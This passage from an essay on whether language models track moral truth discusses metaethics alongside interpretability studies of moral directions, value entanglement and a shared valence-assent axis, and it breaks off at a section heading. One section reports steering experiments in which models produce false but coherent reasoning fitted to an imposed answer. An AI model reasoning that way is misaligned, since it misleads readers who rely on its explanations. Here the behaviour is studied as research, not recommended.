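To test whether a direction tracks moral truth separately from harm and opinion, a researcher would need cases in which an act is wrong although it does no harm and nobody objects, and cases in which an act is permissible although it is harmful and everyone condemns it. Secretly breaking a promise to a dying friend may be an example of the first kind, but classifying it that way relies on someone's judgement, which is another opinion. If the researcher uses an ethical theory to sort the cases instead, she tests whether the direction tracks the features that the theory picks out.

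A second obstacle is that moral properties supervene on natural ones. However a researcher sorts the cases, the wrong ones will differ from the others in some natural respect, and a model state that separates them could be responding to that difference rather than to wrongness itself.

Suppose a model trained only on text from a society that accepted slavery had a "wrongness" state that was high for slavery. This might be the most impressive result a realist could hope for, and it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the state copies prevailing opinion. A realist could say that the model had learned a moral truth that most writers of its training text missed. But an expressivist could say that the model had applied those writers' disapproval of cruelty more consistently than they did, and the hypothesis that the state tracks harm would explain the result equally well.

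### Harman, Sturgeon and the explanation of moral judgements

Gilbert Harman gave a more general reason to doubt that moral truth could regulate anything. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) sets out his example of a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of this observation includes the proton. Harman compares this with someone who sees children set fire to a cat and immediately judges the act wrong. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) put his point, the observer's moral beliefs explain the judgement, and adding that the act really was wrong explains nothing more.

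The argument seems even stronger for a model that learned from human writing. The cat's suffering caused people to react, their reactions led them to write, and their writing shaped the model's activations. We can explain each step without mentioning wrongness. Othello-GPT is more like the physicist, because we can't explain why its training games went as they did without mentioning the rules of Othello.

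Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things, as Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did. He tests this by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. If the children had done nothing wrong, they would not have been engaged in pointless cruelty, and the observer would probably not have condemned them. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) notes on his reply, Sturgeon treats this as an empirical question, and some judgements fail the test. Someone who hates children, and thinks that any child having fun must be doing something wrong, would have condemned them anyway.

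A model can also pass or fail this test. If it had learned "wrong" only from the child-hater's diary, its state would probably be high for a story about a birthday party. The 400 stories are a version of Sturgeon's test in which harm stands in for whatever makes an act wrong. Any version of the test needs such a stand-in, because the researcher needs a view about which changes would stop the act from being wrong. A moral sceptic will say that the researcher has assumed the moral facts she was looking for.

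Harman may have had a different test in mind. Peped's *Summary* of the exchange notes that Sturgeon considers a version that holds all the non-moral facts constant. The question is then whether the observer would still have condemned the children if they had done exactly the same thing and it had not been wrong. Presumably the observer would. But if supervenience holds, this situation is impossible, and a researcher couldn't test it with a pair of texts anyway, since the two would be word for word the same. A property can fail this test and still explain something. The temperature of a gas, for example, can't change while the motion of every molecule stays the same, yet it explains why a balloon expands. This defence works well for naturalists but is less useful to non-naturalists, who deny that wrongness consists of natural facts in the way that temperature consists of molecular motion.

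MIT OpenCourseWare slides give two more replies to Harman. One uses the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The crimson color was enough to make it peck, but if it would have pecked at scarlet too, "red" is arguably the better explanation. Similarly, if one internal state in a model had a high value for cruelty, fraud and betrayal alike, "wrong" might explain the high values better than any of the three. But people condemn all three, so "condemned" would explain them just as well.

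The other reply is that evidence can support a fact even when the fact doesn't explain the evidence. Staying out in the sun too long today is evidence that someone will be sunburnt tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunburn doesn't explain today's behaviour. A non-naturalist could likewise say that if a state reliably responds to the features that make acts wrong, a high reading is evidence of wrongness even if wrongness did nothing to cause it. But to know that the state is reliable in this way, someone must already know which features make acts wrong.

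### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose that all the experiments work, and a researcher finds the property that regulates a model's use of "wrong". On Boyd's causal theory of reference, she would seem to have found what the word is about. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth to show that theories of this kind go astray. In the version in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), maximising happiness regulates how people on Earth use "right". The people of Twin Earth are very like us, but a slightly different property regulates their word, such as conformity to certain duties. The argument then goes:

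1. If a moral word refers to the property that regulates it, "right" refers to different things on the two planets.
2. If so, an Earthling who says "Lying to save a life is right" and a Twin Earthling who says "It is not right" don't contradict each other, any more than a Briton and an American who use "football" for different games.
3. But they do seem to disagree.
4. So a moral word doesn't refer to the property that regulates it.

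Suppose one model is trained on Earth's writing and another on Twin Earth's, and a user asks both whether to lie to save a life. One answers yes and helps write the lie, while the other answers no and refuses to help. A researcher who examined only what regulates the models' moral states would find that the states track different things, and might conclude that moral words have different meanings in the two models, so their answers don't conflict. To the user, the models are giving opposite answers to the same question. This impression of disagreement comes from the states' role in producing advice and refusals in both models. If the impression is correct, knowing what regulates a moral state is not enough to know what the corresponding moral word means.

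Philosophers disagree about how much weight intuitions about Moral Twin Earth should carry as evidence. Muñoz (2014) reports Janice Dowell's view that intuitions about what Twin Earth's words mean have "no probative value", while Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuitions against a similar attack. Väyrynen's defence of Boyd requires that speakers can find out about the property their moral term refers to. A model state that happened to correlate with some property would not meet that condition if the model couldn't use new facts to correct its judgements.

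Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, challenges the second step. He argues that people can have a genuine moral disagreement even if their words refer to different things. His view fits the two models, since they disagree about whether to lie and the user can't follow both, whatever each one's "right" refers to. Boyd's theory could then be correct about reference but leave out part of why moral talk matters. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* poses a harder problem for causal theories by moving the comparison inside a single person. Because it targets theories of what concepts are about, it bears more directly on internal states than an argument about public words does.

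### Whether the word "wrong" refers to anything when a model writes it

Externalists about meaning think that a word's reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. On this view, a model's "wrong" could refer to whatever human speakers refer to, because the model got the word from them, just as someone can use "Peano" to refer to a mathematician he knows nothing true about. The model's internal state could still track something else. A person who uses "gold" to refer to gold but identifies it by colour will mistake fool's gold for gold. Similarly, a model's "wrong" could refer to wrongness while its internal state tracked popular opinion, and the model would then make mistakes wherever popular opinion was mistaken. If this is right, no probe can reveal what the word refers to.

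The main difficulty for this view is that borrowing a word seems to require an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, because keeping the reference requires intending to use the name as others do. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp rejects the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough.

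Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both the externalist view and these repairs. They argue that:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have such intentions.
3. So what language models write has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Wrong" is similarly ambiguous, since "Telling Ana was the wrong thing to do" could mean that it was immoral or just that it was unwise. When a model produces that sentence, they argue, there is no fact about which it means. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to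 spell out the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn a lot by relying on it.

The second premise is weaker. A model starts with the same vector for "bat" whichever meaning is in play, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim, but its layers then revise the vector to fit the context, as they do for the two kinds of "bank". Their account of intentions is also easy to satisfy. On that account, an implicit belief requires internal units that correspond to the parts of some system and vary with the properties of those parts, and an implicit intention is a connection from such representations to behaviour. Othello-GPT's representation of the board state looks a lot like this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that many interpretations fit any set of vectors, but many also fit the firing of Sita's neurons, and they still allow that her concepts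 mean something.

They also have an argument that doesn't depend on how transformers work. Imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. This shows that the weights alone don't determine what the outputs mean, but an externalist already believes that, and will say that the two models' outputs mean different things because the models learned from different communities.

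If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are nevertheless right, a model that writes "That was wrong" makes no claim, so nothing it writes could be a moral truth. The researcher with the 400 stories could still measure whether harm or the crew's opinion changes the internal state that produces those words, and whether that state leads the model to refuse.

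## Whether models separate moral wrongness from other kinds of badness

A good deed, a good sentence and a good watch are good in different ways. People can describe a good deed in terrible grammar, and a thief can wear a good watch. If a model's moral direction also affects how the model judges grammar or watches, the direction represents more than right and wrong.

*Good and Evil*, a 1956 paper by the philosopher Peter Geach, explained how one word can cover all these cases. Geach called an adjective predicative if "x is an A B" splits into "x is a B" and "x is A". "Red" is predicative. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. "Good" is attributive, which means that the noun it describes sets the standard. "Big" works the same way, since a big flea is not a big animal.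 Nobody could therefore find out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car.

Geach concluded that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so. Pigden explains in *Geach on 'Good'* that one of Geach's targets was the non-naturalist G. E. Moore, who used "good" predicatively. Geach also denied that "good" is ambiguous. "The square of" likewise has one meaning, even though there is no single number by which you can multiply every number to get its square. The number being squared determines the result.

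A model could place all its verdicts on one internal scale and still apply the right standard to each. The error to look for is a verdict affected by something irrelevant to its standard, such as a model rating a sentence as less grammatical because the act it describes is morally wrong.

### Kidney donors and cheap watches

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that many models make this mistake. They began with 17 first-person sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They wrote each one in four versions with more and more errors, down to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." The resulting 68 sentences vary morality and grammar independently. Another 68 do the same for morality and price by pairing the same acts with irrelevant objects of different prices. In one, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist,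 and in another, a $39,500 Patek Philippe.

Separate groups of people rated the sentences in the first set for morality and for grammar, from −10 to 10, with an average of 41 ratings per sentence. The morality and grammar ratings were uncorrelated (0.05). Morality and price were also uncorrelated in the second set (0.05), but the researchers used retail prices there instead of asking people to estimate them, so they didn't check whether people would also undervalue a clock that hangs next to a fraudster.

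The models rated ten sentences at a time on similar scales. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral ratings correlated with grammatical ratings at 0.46 and with economic ratings at 0.73. The model's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 and were almost unaffected by grammar or price, but its grammatical and economic ratings shifted with a sentence's morality. It rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it 8.22. A sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water contains one of the planted errors, but the model rated its grammar 9.29, while people rated it 4.95.

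The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with retail price (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
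| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues report the grammar effect in most open-weight models but not in closed ones. That holds for the recent closed models, but GPT-3.5, also closed, had one of the largest grammar effects. Two closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, showed the price effect. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since parameter count had almost no correlation with either effect (0.03 and −0.08). The strongest models in the study kept the three kinds of value apart in their ratings.

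### Reversing the moral direction

To test whether the confusion also appears in the activations, Cho and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction for each kind of value. They contrasted 48 sentences about good acts with 48 about bad ones for morality, correct sentences with faulty ones for grammar, and expensive objects with cheap ones for price. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the 68 sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. Although the grammar direction was built from bland sentences about shopping and football, the morality of the act affected a sentence's position along that direction more than the number of errors did. Errors had no detectable effect on a sentence's position along the moral direction in that layer.

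The results for price match the ratings less well. Positions along the moral and economic directions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B but at −0.80 in layer 17, where better deeds were closer to the cheap end of the economic direction. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B showed a similar inversion in their middle layers. Yet all three models gave higher price ratings when the deed was good, so the angle between two directions is a poor predictor of whether one judgement will raise or lower another.

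Base models also had overlapping directions, so training to predict text is enough to produce some entanglement. Tuning can change that entanglement a great deal. In one layer of Mistral-Small 24B, the correlation between morality and price differed by 1.31 between the base and tuned versions. A difference greater than 1 means that one correlation was positive and the other negative.

The researchers then reversed directions instead of removing them, which they call double ablation:

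h′ = h − 2(h·u)u

An activation 3 units towards "good" ends up 3 units towards "bad". They chose this version because single ablation gave unreliable results, though they aren't sure why.

Reversing the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B's middle layers lowered the model's agreement with human moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. It also improved the model's agreement with human grammar ratings and raised its agreement with retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer. Results were similar in the other two models. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, stayed the same. This rules out general damage, although reversing a random direction would have been a useful further check.

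Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information normally interferes with the other judgements. That is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation for the improvement. Suppose a price rating is a sum of three parts, which depend on price, morality and noise. Reversing the moral part would make good deeds lower the rating by as much as they used to raise it, and the agreement with retail prices would not change at all. Even removing the moral part completely would raise the agreement only to

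0.20 / √(1 − 0.73²) ≈ 0.29

The intervention must also have made the ratings more sensitive to price, or less noisy. If this direction carried all of the model's information about morality, reversing it should have made the moral ratings' agreement with people negative. That agreement was still 0.68, so the model probably has other copies of the information, and the reversed copy may have partly cancelled them.

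### Pleasantness, rating scales and rare sentences

The models might be responding to valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant something is, since good deeds are more pleasant to read about than atrocities. Two papers provide independent evidence of a broad valence scale. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a valence direction in several families of models. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), steering a model along an axis derived from value judgements also shifted its ratings of the sentiment of news headlines.

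Cho and colleagues tested this explanation with scenes that are pleasant or unpleasant but morally neutral, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 models with a significant grammar effect, valence correlated with grammar ratings at 0.18 on average, compared with 0.37 for morality, and only one of the 11 valence correlations was significant. The researchers infer that moral content drives the grammar effect and valence does not. This inference is a little too strong, and valence could plausibly account for part of the effect. All 11 correlations were positive, 68 sentences are too few to detect a correlation of 0.18 reliably, and finding a dead rat is much less bad than a massacre.

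Valence matters more for price. It correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of the 19 models that showed the moral version of the effect. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for morality, so pleasant events such as a warm spring morning were tied to the price ratings at least as strongly as good deeds such as donating a kidney. A further test paired good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones. After controlling for valence, Qwen2.5 7B's ratings still showed a correlation of 0.46 between morality and price, and 0.30 between morality and grammar. But morality and valence still correlated at 0.57 or more in these sentences, and the valence ratings came from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both morality and valence seem to affect Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings.

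The rating format also contributes to the entanglement. All the scales ran from −10 to 10, so a cheap watch gets a negative number, as a wicked act does. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the grammar effect in all 11 models and left the price effect in only 4 of 19. Defining each kind of value helped less, and adding a few rated examples often made the entanglement worse. The instructions for price could also be misread. They referred to "the purchasable good involved in the scenario", but some of the immoral scenarios involve other goods, such as counterfeit medicine or a crashed car. A model that priced the medicine instead of the clock would appear to confuse morality with money. Such misreadings can't explain the results with hot baths and spring mornings, though, and no feature of the format explains the overlap in base models, which the researchers never asked for ratings.

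Cho and colleagues suspect that the entanglement starts in the training text, where writers use "good" for deeds, sentences and objects, and that later training on rewarded answers reinforces it. They have not tested this directly, but they did rule out two simpler explanations. The first is that wicked acts and bad grammar are both rare in text. Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammatical ratings still correlated at 0.49 when they held perplexity fixed, and at 0.40 in a set of sentences matched for perplexity. The second is that famous brands distorted the price direction. Replacing the brand names with generic descriptions, such as "Banksy painting" with "famous painting", strengthened the direction's overlap with morality in all three models they examined.

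### A shared verdict with separate standards

The moral direction could mix morality with other properties. Its good examples include hiding a hunted child from soldiers, and its bad ones include releasing nanobots that dissolve a city. These examples differ in scale and strangeness as well as in morality.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used much closer contrasts. The phrases in each pair differ by one to three tokens, as in "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Some pairs differ morally, others differ in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and a third group describes things that are simply better or worse. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs whose ratings matched those categories.

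They then looked at attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. For each head, they copied its output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one and measured the change e in the model's verdict. A head's share of the total for pair i is

share of head h = |e_ih| / (sum of |e_ik| over all heads k)

In each of 14 models, researchers tested the ten heads that an earlier set of moral sentences had picked out. When the phrase ended in "is morally", these heads had the same average share for moral pairs as for the other norms (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90. A steering direction built only from non-moral norms also moved moral verdicts in every model. The heads are part of a general system for calling things good or bad, but a researcher who had looked only at moral sentences would have called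 them moral.

Sparse-autoencoder features were even more misleading, because those that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mainly to the word "morally". Phrases about non-moral subjects, such as a harvest, activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did when they ended in "is morally".

The models can still identify which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues added "is a matter of" to each phrase and had the models complete it, every model favoured the raters' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts, against 20% by chance. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing or swapping the direction for the moral standard weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all.

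This is close to what Geach's squares suggest, which is that models use one scale for verdicts and represent the standard separately. But each of these pairs varies only one standard, so the experiment couldn't show whether a wicked act lowers a verdict on grammar. Cho and colleagues varied two standards at once. Qwen2.5 7B, which is in both studies, seems to distinguish the standards but still let the wrong one affect its answer.

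### Disapproval, error or a bad inference

Entanglement between moral wrongness and other kinds of badness seems to support expressivism. Some of Geach's opponents at Oxford held that "good" always commends, whatever it is applied to. If a single state of approval or disapproval underlies all of a model's verdicts, disapproval of an act could easily affect how the model evaluates the sentence that reports it.

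But people don't show the spillover. Their ratings of morality and grammar were uncorrelated, so the attitude they express with "wrong" doesn't affect their opinion of the grammar. Gibbard ties moral judgement specifically to guilt and anger, and by that standard a general dislike is too crude to be moral disapproval. Price also fits poorly, since someone can commend a $25 watch and think a $39,500 one absurd. Geach thought that commending was not the basic function of "good". Calling someone a good burglar describes the burglar's skill without recommending them, except perhaps to someone who needs a burglar, such as a commando leader.

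A moral realist can call entanglement an error. The model's moral state tracks roughly what people's moral judgements track, as the correlation of 0.97 suggests, and the model then wrongly uses that state to answer a question about grammar. Realism is compatible with this result but didn't predict it, so the result doesn't support realism. A follower of Moore might hope that the shared direction represents plain goodness. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that plain goodness exists, because a model can represent things that don't exist.

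Inferentialists can describe the affected models' error more exactly, as a move from "That was wrong" to "That sentence is ungrammatical" that no rule of moral language permits. This counts against the assumption that a competent model's internal links match the public rules, at least for those models when they answer immediately. An inferentialist could reply that those models aren't fully competent. The evidence supports this reply, since the grammar effect disappears with step-by-step reasoning and is missing from the strongest models.

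None of the three accounts supports reading every moral direction as a purely moral feature. Cho and colleagues' direction had passed the usual checks. It predicted human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios and had no significant correlation with the size of animals or the temperature of American states. Its influence on judgements of grammar and price appeared only when it was tested with questions about other kinds of value. Most moral directions in earlier studies have not been tested this way, although Yu and colleagues removed some of what moral and non-moral faults have in common by using breaches of social convention as a comparison.

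The test would be easy to add to the case of Tom's car. After raising the state thought to represent wrongness, a researcher could ask the model what the neighbour's watch is worth and whether Tom's advertisement is grammatical. Asking for the car's price would be a bad choice, because failing brakes do make a car worth less.

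## Whether a model's moral judgement works like belief or like approval

Suppose a state passes the test with the watch, so that raising it makes a model condemn Tom for selling his car but doesn't change the model's assessment of the neighbour's watch or Tom's grammar. The state could still work like a belief that the sale was wrong, or like disapproval of the sale. Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires and similar attitudes by their direction of fit.

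### What a state is supposed to match

Beliefs should change to match the world, whereas acting on a desire is meant to make the world match it. This difference is called direction of fit. An architect's drawing of a house and a surveyor's can be identical, but if both show a window where the wall is blank, only the surveyor's needs correcting. Similarly, a researcher can't tell a state's direction of fit from the numbers in an activation alone, and has to examine what causes the state to change and what effects it has.

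A thermostat shows how an intervention could help distinguish belief from approval. It stores the temperature it measures (say 17 degrees) and the temperature someone has set (say 20). If an engineer overwrites the measured value with 25, the heating goes off, but the sensor soon restores the true reading. The measured value is belief-like because evidence corrects it. If she overwrites the set value with 25 instead, nothing corrects it and the heating runs until the room reaches 25, which makes that value more like a desire.

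A similar experiment on a model would raise the "wrong" state once, while the model reads about Tom's sale, and then let it read that a mechanic passed the brakes that morning. A belief-like state should then fall back. Ordinary steering can't show this if it adds the same vector at every token, because it keeps raising the state after the model reads about the mechanic. If the state did fall after being raised only once, that would show that it responds to evidence, but not that it is a belief rather than disapproval, because people also stop disapproving of an act when they learn that they had the facts wrong. Belief and disapproval differ more clearly in how they affect conduct.

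### Verdicts that motivate

Motivational internalism is the claim that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. If Ben sincerely thinks it is wrong to repeat the gossip, he must be at least slightly inclined to keep quiet, even if he repeats it anyway. Externalists think he could be sincere and have no such inclination, because the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as wanting to be decent. Expressivists use internalism to argue that moral judgements are not ordinary beliefs, since ordinary beliefs motivate only together with a desire. Some realists accept internalism but hold that moral beliefs are an exception and can motivate without a separate desire.

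For a model, the dispute becomes whether the state behind a verdict needs help from a goal. A researcher could raise the state and ask for Tom's next advertisement, with or without an instruction to behave decently, and record the probability r of a refusal. The quantity that matters is the effect without the instruction:

r(state raised, no goal) − r(state normal, no goal)

An internalist expects a positive effect, while an externalist expects roughly zero. But tuning teaches most models to behave decently whatever the prompt contains, and leaving out a sentence doesn't remove that goal, so an externalist can explain a positive effect fairly easily. An internalist would find an effect near zero harder to explain, provided the model really had judged that Tom acted wrongly.

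### One axis for support, pleasantness and truth

If moral verdicts work like beliefs, they might share an internal state with factual judgements. Lu, Song and Wang, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found what looks like such a state. They gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to choose A for support or B for opposition, or to rate its support from 0 to 9. They then used principal component analysis, which finds, without labels, the direction along which a set of activations varies most.

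They focused on layer 28 of 48, where the directions from the two answer formats were most alike. The first component at that layer explained 26.3% of the variance in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's verdict at 0.892. No other component had a correlation with the verdict above 0.3.

Lu, Song and Wang repeated the analysis on two other tasks. In one, the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. In the other, it judged whether claims like "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. Positions along the value axis correlated at 0.964 with positions along the word axis and at 0.995 with positions along the alphabet axis. The researchers named their direction the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine what is good with what the model accepts as true.

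Steering along it affected both areas. Pushing the activations up made the model favour "correct" over "incorrect" in a bare choice between the two words (a slope of 0.80), but had no detectable effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana" (0.03). Steering also changed the model's answers to factual questions.

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 make the axes look more alike than they are. They compare the positions of the same items along two axes. The directions themselves correlated at only 0.556 for words and 0.640 for the alphabet, which corresponds to angles of about 56 and 50 degrees. Both sets of figures can be right because the alphabet task varies little besides whether the answer is "right" or "wrong". Suppose the positions along its own axis have a standard deviation of 10. Along a direction whose cosine with that axis is 0.64, the same variation has a standard deviation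 of 6.4. If everything else adds a standard deviation of 0.65, the two sets of positions correlate at

6.4 / √(6.4² + 0.65²) ≈ 0.995

The result held in eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In each one, steering along the model's own axis moved its value judgements and its ratings of news headlines. Lu, Song and Wang used only the range of steering strengths over which the value judgements moved steadily, which partly guarantees the effect on those judgements but not the effect on headlines. The overlap with truth was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where positions correlated at 0.741 and the directions at 0.382.

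### Arguments made to fit a verdict

Steering also changed the models' arguments. Lu, Song and Wang asked factual questions, had the model write out its reasoning before answering, and steered it towards the wrong answer. Another model scored whether the reasoning was factually correct and whether it supported the answer. With stronger steering, the model reasoned soundly less often and made several kinds of error, including false reasoning that supported the false answer. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h".

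Sometimes the model supported the answer it was pushed towards just by choosing which facts to mention. When asked about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes". False but coherent arguments became more common in all eight models, and the larger models were no more resistant.

Lu, Song and Wang conclude that the axis makes reasoning subordinate to a verdict. The experiment doesn't quite establish that the verdict comes first. The push acted on the model while it wrote its reasons as well as while it answered, and "i comes before h" is also a claim that the model could accept or reject. The push may simply have made the model accept one false claim after another. Applying the push only before the reasoning starts would better test whether an early verdict shapes the argument.

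When experimenters altered the model's internal state, its conclusions on 30 debatable claims, such as "Aliens have visited Earth", moved further than its reasons did (slopes of 0.79 and 0.47). Beliefs have a direction of fit: they are supposed to change to match the evidence. A state that makes the model adjust the evidence instead looks unlike a belief. But because the experimenters controlled the state, we can't tell whether it would have changed in response to the evidence if left alone.

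### Turning the question round

The axis may encode only that the model is about to give an affirmative answer, since "support", "positive" and "right" are all affirmative. The prompts for all three tasks also named the favourable answer first, and in the rating formats the favourable end was always the high number. The axis therefore doesn't establish that the good and the true are one thing for these models, though Lu, Song and Wang mention the Socratic idea that virtue is knowledge.

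The results on the alphabet task partly support this deflationary reading. Gemma-2 9B got only 51% of those questions right. Positions along the axis perfectly separated the claims it accepted from those it rejected (1.000), but separated true claims from false ones at only 0.706, where 0.5 is chance. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than it predicted the truth. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, where the axis scored 0.938 for the model's answers and 0.999 for the truth, so it must encode more there than the coming answer.

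The control that would decide this is to reverse the answer format, so that "yes" means false or bad. For the alphabet task, the predictions are:

| Question | Correct answer | Position if the axis tracks truth | Position if it tracks "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that A comes before B? | Yes | High | High |
| Is it true that B comes before A? | No | Low | Low |
| Is it false that A comes before B? | No | High | Low |
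| Is it false that B comes before A? | Yes | Low | High |

Only the last two rows distinguish the hypotheses, and the published prompts for this task contain no questions like them. Steering should also distinguish the hypotheses. If the model is asked "Is it false that A comes before B?", steering it upward along the axis should produce more "no" answers if the axis tracks truth, and more "yes" answers if it tracks "yes". A researcher could run the same test for value by asking whether an act is bad.

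If the "yes" prediction were confirmed, the result would still be ambiguous, because someone who answers "yes" to "Is it false that B comes before A?" both accepts a claim and produces a word. Using "A" to mean "no" and "B" to mean "yes" would show whether the axis follows acceptance or the choice of symbol. The single-word pairs already provide some evidence that it doesn't follow the symbol, because the researchers balanced the order of the options there.

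Even if the results matched the "true" prediction, the model could still represent goodness and truth separately, because the two never conflict in these tasks. They do conflict in "Smallpox killed millions of people", which is true but terrible, and in "A vaccine has wiped out malaria", which is false but would be wonderful. If a model had one scale for both, the horror of the first statement should push its judgement towards "false", and the appeal of the second should push it towards "true". Some models show this kind of spillover between morality, grammar and price, and this result would extend it to truth.

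The axis seems most likely to encode acceptance. If so, a moral verdict shares a state with the belief that A comes before B, which would fit cognitivism. It would fit Incurvati and Schlöder's account equally well, since they hold that "wrong" expresses plain assent that commits the speaker to disapproval. It would be harder to reconcile with Ayer's view that "wrong" expresses disapproval instead of assent. Blackburn calls moral judgements beliefs in a minimal sense, so a shared state of acceptance would be a problem for him only if it fully explained moral judgement. An axis for acceptance also leaves open whether the verdict motivates anything.

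### Calling an act wrong while disclaiming disapproval

Researchers can test a linguistic counterpart of internalism on people. "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining" sounds absurd even though it could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The usual explanation is that asserting something expresses the belief that it's true. If calling an act wrong expresses disapproval in the same way, then "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as absurd.

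Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, tested this in four studies. A preliminary study found no detectable difference between Moore's paradox with "wrong" and with "common". In the other three, English speakers said whether certain sentences made sense. Each sentence called an act such as murder wrong and then added "but", followed by one of four endings:

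- "I don't think that it is wrong"
- "Ann doesn't think that it is wrong"
- "I don't disapprove of it"
- "Bill doesn't disapprove of it"

The versions about Ann and Bill provide a baseline, since other people may well disagree with the speaker. The researchers also replaced murder with volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified "what she did", so that horror at the act would not be the main influence on the answers.

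In all three studies, participants accepted "I don't disapprove" less often than "Bill doesn't disapprove". The difference was smaller than the one between "I don't think" and "Ann doesn't think". In the first study, participants accepted "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" and its variants about half the time.

Some participants may have taken "wrong" to mean "what society calls wrong". Soria-Ruiz and Franzén tested this by adding "that's my opinion" after the moral claim. With this addition, the acceptance rate their statistical model estimates for a typical participant fell to about 15%, and the gap between "I" and "Bill" grew. Adding "under any circumstance" instead also lowered the rate, to about 18%, but didn't detectably widen the gap, so that phrase may just have made every sentence more awkward.

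The claim that disapproval has the weaker effect needs some caution. The researchers excluded anyone who did not find Moore's paradox odd, which removed 32 of the 80 participants in the first of the three studies and 47 of 100 in the second. They tested for this with the same "think" sentences that they then compared with the "disapprove" sentences, which guarantees a large effect for "think" but not for "disapprove".

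The results support an imperfect link between the word "wrong" and disapproval. They support internalism only indirectly, because they concern what people can comfortably say, and disapproving of something is not the same as being moved to avoid it. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén themselves find "Murder is wrong, but I nevertheless plan to do it" acceptable. A language model would probably reproduce the whole pattern, because it learned from people who talk this way. If it avoided writing "I don't disapprove" after calling something wrong, that would only show how it uses English, so a test of motivation has to examine what the model does.

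### Judging one way and acting another

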